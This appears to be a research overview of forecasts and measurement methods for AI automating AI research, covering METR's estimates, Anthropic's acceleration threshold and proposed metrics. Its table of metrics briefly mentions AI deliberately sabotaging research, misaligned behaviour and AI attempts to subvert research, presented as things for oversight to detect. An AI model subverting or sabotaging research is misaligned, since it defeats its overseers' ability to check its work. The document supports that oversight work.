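In March 2025 Anthropic made a bolder forecast, telling the White House's science office that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical. The deadline has not quite passed, but the forecast looks too early, at least for AI research. In October 2026 METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

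### Forecasts that 2026 has tested

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. That forecast was too low if METR's central estimate is right. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by the start of April AI was making engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6x as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15x to 1.2x as fast.

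*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's October figures imply AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. That is 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Even the top of Greenblatt's range would then account for less than half of the gain.

Greenblatt could still be right. METR said an overall speed-up of 1.3x would not surprise it, and if AI caused 80 per cent of that gain, its contribution would be about 1.24x. Greenblatt also expected AI to help Anthropic more than its rivals, so the industry average may be lower. But Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

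In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long AI models' "time horizon" would be by the end of the year, and within two months the forecast looked too low. The time horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The size of the error is hard to judge because METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

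Lifland and colleagues' group, the AI Futures Project, missed by more and with less warning. The group is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly in 2027. In August 2026 its members used a detailed model to forecast how much AI would speed up progress. Even in the most aggressive version, by Daniel Kokotajlo, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4 per cent. If METR is right, the actual pace is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which the group had come to think was too fast.

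### Revisions after METR's report

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

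They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement linearly gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7x, gives February 2027. These results are less independent than they seem, because all of them depend on recent data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of such data.

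*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that changes to the model had moved the group's median date for full automation of coding by three to five years since April 2025. These changes in method moved the date more than the new evidence from those months did. Since improving the model can shift the forecast by years, the forecast can't be precise to within a few months.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects full automation much sooner, because AI is better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. The METR report only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation on a fixed stock of chips. A doubled pace of progress is evidence against the view that scarce compute would prevent almost any speed-up, but compute could still become the bottleneck later. That evidence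 is weaker if growth in experiment compute caused part of the doubling.

Others revised their views at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Many of these people were reacting to the same report, which had most of its strongest evidence redacted, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in the report.

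The forecasts also concern different events:

| Forecast or threshold | What has to happen | Faster progress required | Role left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot survey | Effective compute grows much faster for two years | 3x | Any |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold | Capabilities improve faster, plausibly because of AI | 2x | Any |
| Clark | AI can build its own successor | None | None |
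| OpenAI's 2028 target | AI does research on deep learning and alignment | None | Supervision |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best people without AI | None | Optional |

Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, while the event in METR's survey is still a forecast. Clark could also be right about 2028 even if no acceleration follows.

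### Sceptics who look beyond capability

Sceptics can now accept that AI is improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it a transformative technology and expect rapid progress to continue. They argue that AI's effects on society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless institutions change how they test medicines.

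That argument concerns the world outside the laboratory, and an AI company could automate its research long before hospitals changed. Kapoor and colleagues also make an argument that applies directly to the research loop. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and point out that most tests of self-improvement use the first kind. Their own evidence is the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

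METR's capability update of 20 November supports them. In it, models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. This is a weakness in the research loop itself, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

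If METR's estimate is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up greatly despite this weakness, because people there still supply the judgement. By Amdahl's law, hard-to-check work would eventually limit the speed-up, but a company whose pace of progress has only doubled could still be far from that limit, so the bottleneck sceptics predict might not show up in its results for some time.

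## How to measure whether the loop sustains itself

Many of the newest forecasts rely on one year of progress at one company, which was hiring people and buying chips throughout. To find out whether its loop sustains itself, a company has to work out whether its software progress would have sped up without the extra people and chips. For the loop to sustain itself, AI's growing help must outweigh the growing difficulty of research, which the growth models write as r × m × n > 1. Cunningham and colleagues think tracking this product, and extrapolating when it might pass 1, is arguably the most important empirical task in the debate.

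A company can run the test without knowing r, m and n separately, by comparing two periods:

test result = change in the pace of software progress ÷ change explained by people and chips

Suppose training efficiency grew twice as fast this year as last year, and the extra staff and chips alone would have made it grow 1.5 times as fast. Dividing 2 by 1.5 removes the effect of the extra staff and chips and leaves 1.33. This ratio combines the speedup from better AI with the slowdown from harder problems. A ratio above 1 means the speedup was larger, so progress would have accelerated even with the same staff and chips as last year.

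### What to measure

Capability growth is the loop's output. A company should date each model from the day its researchers could first use it, since models do research before they are released. Even with this dating, capability growth lags behind the other measures, because a discovery affects it only once it is part of a finished model.

To calculate efficiency growth from capability growth, a company also needs to know how much compute went into each model. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates for models since 2024, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the figures, including the compute used in post-training. They also ask for spending on experiment compute, by research area and over time. Existing estimates give experiment compute as a share of a company's research compute, but the calculation depends on its share of all research spending, including salaries.

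Public headcounts include salespeople and office managers, so Cunningham and colleagues want separate figures for researchers and engineers, broken down by seniority. A fall in headcount would be a late sign of automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. A company might therefore keep hiring as long as some steps still depend on people.

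Inference used for research, the compute that runs AI researchers and coding agents, is an earlier sign because companies pay for it before the results reach a new model. It is also one of the largest gaps in the published data.

To combine these inputs into one growth rate for research effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight each by its share of spending:

growth of research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth rate) over all inputs

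At a hypothetical company, staff take a third of the budget and double in a year, experiment compute takes half and triples, and inference takes a sixth and grows tenfold. Weighting the natural logarithm of each growth factor by its budget share gives 0.69/3 + 1.10/2 + 2.30/6, or about 1.16, so research effort grows by a factor of e^1.16, or about 3.2. Budget shares are the right weights only if the company divides its budget sensibly.

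Dividing the change in total research spending by the change in prices gives a cross-check on the growth in research effort. If spending rose 2.4-fold while average prices fell by a quarter, effort again rose 3.2-fold. No ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to construct one.

Another proposed measure is the share of technical advances that AI produces, but a simple count could mislead. If people find one 2x compute multiplier in a year and AI finds ten improvements of 5 per cent each, AI has produced 91 per cent of the advances but only 41 per cent of the total gain on a log scale. A company could record every method it adopts, the size of the gain, and who proposed, coded and judged the method. Recording these roles separately matters because a person may have supplied the plan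 that an agent carried out.

A company should measure training efficiency at several scales. It could train models with last year's methods and with this year's, using 1%, 10% and 100% of its usual compute. If the new methods outperform the old ones only in the largest runs, part of the gain depends on having more chips.

| Measurement | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Early | A model may be able to do the work before staff rely on it |
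| Inference used for research | Early | Companies pay for agents before their discoveries reach a model |
| AI's share of adopted advances | Fairly early | Researchers adopt a method before the next model is finished |
| Training efficiency at several scales | Fairly early | Small runs can reveal a gain before the next large one |
| Capability growth | Late | It requires finished models |
| Research headcount | Late | People may stay valuable until automation is nearly complete |

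Growth in training and experiment compute doesn't say whether AI is helping. A company needs it to interpret everything else.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory's effective compute grows 12-fold in one year and 36-fold in the next, while its physical training compute quadruples each year. Dividing the growth in effective compute by four gives the gain from better methods, which is 3-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. On a log scale, the first year's growth is ln 12, or 2.485, the sum of 1.386 from physical compute and 1.099 from methods.

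| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 12x | 36x |
| Growth in physical training compute | 4x | 4x |
| Growth in training efficiency | 3x | 9x |
| Chips' share of the growth | 56% | 39% |
| Methods' share of the growth | 44% | 61% |

A ninefold gain is two triplings, so software progress was twice as fast in the second year. Overall progress was only 1.44 times as fast (ln 36 ÷ ln 12), because training compute grew at the same rate as before. If training compute had instead grown 12-fold in the second year, the same 36-fold overall gain would have meant another threefold improvement in methods, and software progress would not have sped up.

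The next step is to estimate how much of the doubled software pace came from outside inputs. If staff and experiment compute count equally and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, research effort from outside inputs is the square root of the product of staff and experiment compute. Each figure below is 2 divided by the factor by which that effort grew.

| Experiment compute in year two, relative to year one | Result with the same staff | Result with twice the staff |
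|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Twice as much | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Four times as much | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If staff stays the same and experiment compute doubles, the loop passes the test. If experiment compute quadruples instead, the added chips account for the entire speed-up, and the loop is exactly at the threshold. If staff also doubled, progress would have slowed without the new people and chips, even though the company was improving its methods faster than ever. Staff and experiment compute have both recently grown about threefold a year, which would put the result at 0.67.

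The verdict also depends on the weight given to compute and on how much research effort is duplicated. With the same staff and four times the compute, raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the result from 1.0 to 0.8. If duplication is so heavy that doubling effort raises the pace by only 1.4x, the result rises to 1.4. A company would need its own estimates of both numbers before it could trust a result near 1.

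The result can also depend on the scale at which efficiency is measured. Suppose the second year's methods are nine times as efficient in the largest new runs but only five times as efficient at the previous year's compute budget, while the first year's 3x gain holds at any scale. At a fixed scale, software progress was then 1.46 times as fast in the second year (ln 5 ÷ ln 3). If experiment compute doubled and staff stayed the same, the result drops from 1.4 to 1.04, which is too close to the threshold to support a firm conclusion.

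The example leaves out the chips that run AI researchers. If a company buys ten times as many of these chips and runs ten times as many AI researchers, it has added an outside input and should subtract that contribution too. It should not subtract the gain from a better model doing more research on the same chips, because that gain is the feedback it is trying to measure.

To test whether the loop sustains itself, the company has to subtract all growth in experiment compute, because a self-sustaining loop would have to work without any of it. If the company were instead explaining what caused a speed-up, it would count only the growth above the old trend.

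### Ways to get the wrong answer

Capability scores become unreliable as models approach the maximum on the available benchmarks, a problem that Kinniment and colleagues describe for tests related to AI research. To check for this, a company can remove every benchmark on which its best model scores above, for example, 90 per cent and fit the trend again. If the pace changes a lot, the original figure depended on a few tests where models had little room left to improve. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids this problem, but Chan and colleagues note that the compute needed to score 50 per cent on a benchmark could keep falling while the best achievable score stayed at 75 per cent.

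Training aimed at the index can also raise scores without making models better at research. A company could check for this by keeping some tests secret from the teams that train its models and comparing gains on those tests with gains on the index. Perplexity on unseen text is another check on pretraining, though it doesn't measure most of what post-training adds.

A single large release can bend a trend line. To check for this, a company can refit the trend with each model left out in turn, and it can wait for several more model generations before calling the faster pace a trend.

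Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret, because they can err in either direction. Staff may overestimate AI's help, as participants did in METR's first trial, but Chan and colleagues describe two reasons they may underestimate it. People who get used to AI expect more before they call something a meaningful boost, and they may leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely because they no longer think of them as part of the job. A company could run a timed trial with some of the people it surveyed, then use the difference between their reported and measured gains to correct the survey.

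### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. Some measure the speed of research, and others measure whether people can still oversee it.

| Kind | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly gains in compute efficiency |
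| Surveys | Productivity gains reported by staff; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute between activities; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

Two of the organisational metrics would fill gaps in the test for a self-sustaining loop. How a company divides its compute would show how much goes to running AI researchers, and compute's share of research spending might rise as AI replaces human labour. Neither metric is conclusive. Compute's share, for example, also rises when chips become more expensive or a company plans a larger training run. Chan and colleagues consider both metrics fairly easy to collect. They suggest that governments set up confidential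 reporting for such sensitive figures, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

Labs could measure how researchers spend their time by monitoring their screens with software and using AI to sort the activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. These measurements would replace the guesses about coding time that estimates of uplift depend on. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, such as on a walk, and staff might reasonably object to the surveillance.

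The survey of high-stakes decisions covers the part of research that AI has been slowest to take over. Whenever a company approved a large training run or divided compute between teams, the people responsible would record whether AI had supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation they adopted. If AI supplied the adopted recommendation in a rising share of decisions, that would suggest human judgement was becoming less of a bottleneck. The survey would not measure whether the decisions were good, and some researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

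Chan and colleagues want people to read the metrics together. If AI's role in important decisions grows while defects in its work increase, the company may be automating faster than it can check the results. Part of its apparent speed could disappear later, when researchers have to find and fix the errors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported such figures, including productivity and how often people intervene in agents' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has said what level of these metrics would trigger limits.

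### Randomised access inside a company

None of these records fully separates AI's effect from the habits of the people who use it most. Good teams may adopt new models first and also get more chips. A company could remove this problem by randomly assigning teams its newest model or an older one, then comparing how many useful advances each group makes. Cunningham and colleagues want a trial of this kind to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 had a similar design but used a single eight-hour task.

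The size of the trial depends largely on which models it compares. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a self-sustaining loop needs about 15 per cent more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the models are one point apart, the trial has to detect a 15 per cent difference, which is hard because some teams accomplish much more than others in any month. If output typically varies by a factor of about 1.6, a company would need about 200 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the models are five points apart, the difference needed for a self-sustaining loop is about twofold (1.15⁵), and eight teams in each group would be enough.

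Eight teams working at half speed for a month would lose four team-months of research, which is modest for a large company. However, teams share code and results, so discoveries made with the new model would also help the teams without it and make the model's effect look smaller than it is. Keeping the groups apart would reduce that problem but prevent useful collaboration. Managers would also want to exempt teams with urgent deadlines, which would leave some of the most important work out of the trial.

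Randomising experiment compute, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would probably slow a company's research more. The chips would still be used for research, but the company would assign them by lottery instead of giving them to its most promising projects. A team with a good idea might have to wait while a weaker project used ten times its usual compute. A company could limit the slowdown by randomising only part of its experiment compute.

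The best experiment would give some teams a better model, some more chips, some both and some neither. If a better model helps much more when the team also has more chips, scarce compute is likely to limit the loop. If it helps just as much without the extra chips, AI can make up for at least some of the shortage.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Companies have written some measures of accelerating research into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

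- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

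Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The invented laboratory, which went from 12x to 36x, would need 144x to have doubled its pace. Because readers could have misunderstood its earlier wording, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress.

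The policy requires more evidence about the size of the acceleration than about its cause, which only has to be plausible. The earlier pace must have lasted for at least three model generations, but the policy sets no minimum for the faster pace. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, and to have at least one outside expert review its risk reports.

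The threshold also doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself. A company could reach it with AI's help while still depending on new staff and chips to offset the growing difficulty of research. A slower company could miss it despite having a self-sustaining loop, because the loop had only just begun to accelerate.

### METR's criticisms of how Anthropic judged its progress

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It relied on the survey because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as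 one who thought it was zero.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises the wording of Anthropic's staff survey. The survey opened by telling staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the table with the main question covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on worrying answers can make the model look safer even if everyone is honest.

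METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based this conclusion partly on its own tests and the model's months of public use, because Anthropic's evidence alone would not have been enough. METR recommended adding a "<1%" option to the survey. It also recommended tracking training efficiency and research spending, which could give earlier warning.

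By August 2026, the question was whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace. In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2x, but METR calculated from an unpublished indicator that it was only just below, at 1.97x. Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

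Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The August dispute shows how hard it is to set a sharp threshold for an uncertain quantity. An estimate of 1.97 is practically the same as 2 but falls short of the threshold. The confidence interval for METR's later estimate of 1.9x extended well above and below it. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra argued that it had already done so. A clearer policy would specify how likely a doubling has to be before the company acts, such as a 25 per cent chance.

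### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the lower level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The early indicator for the higher level was an AI agent better than human research scientists, and the late indicator was a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

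For the invented laboratory, five times the normal pace would mean effective compute growing about 250,000-fold in a year (12⁵). OpenAI's late indicator therefore required far more than Anthropic's doubling, and a company might have little time to respond once it appeared. The early indicator avoids that delay but depends on tests of research ability, which may not reflect the whole job.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered models that had helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, but gave no number for "substantially". It had a separate capability level for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.
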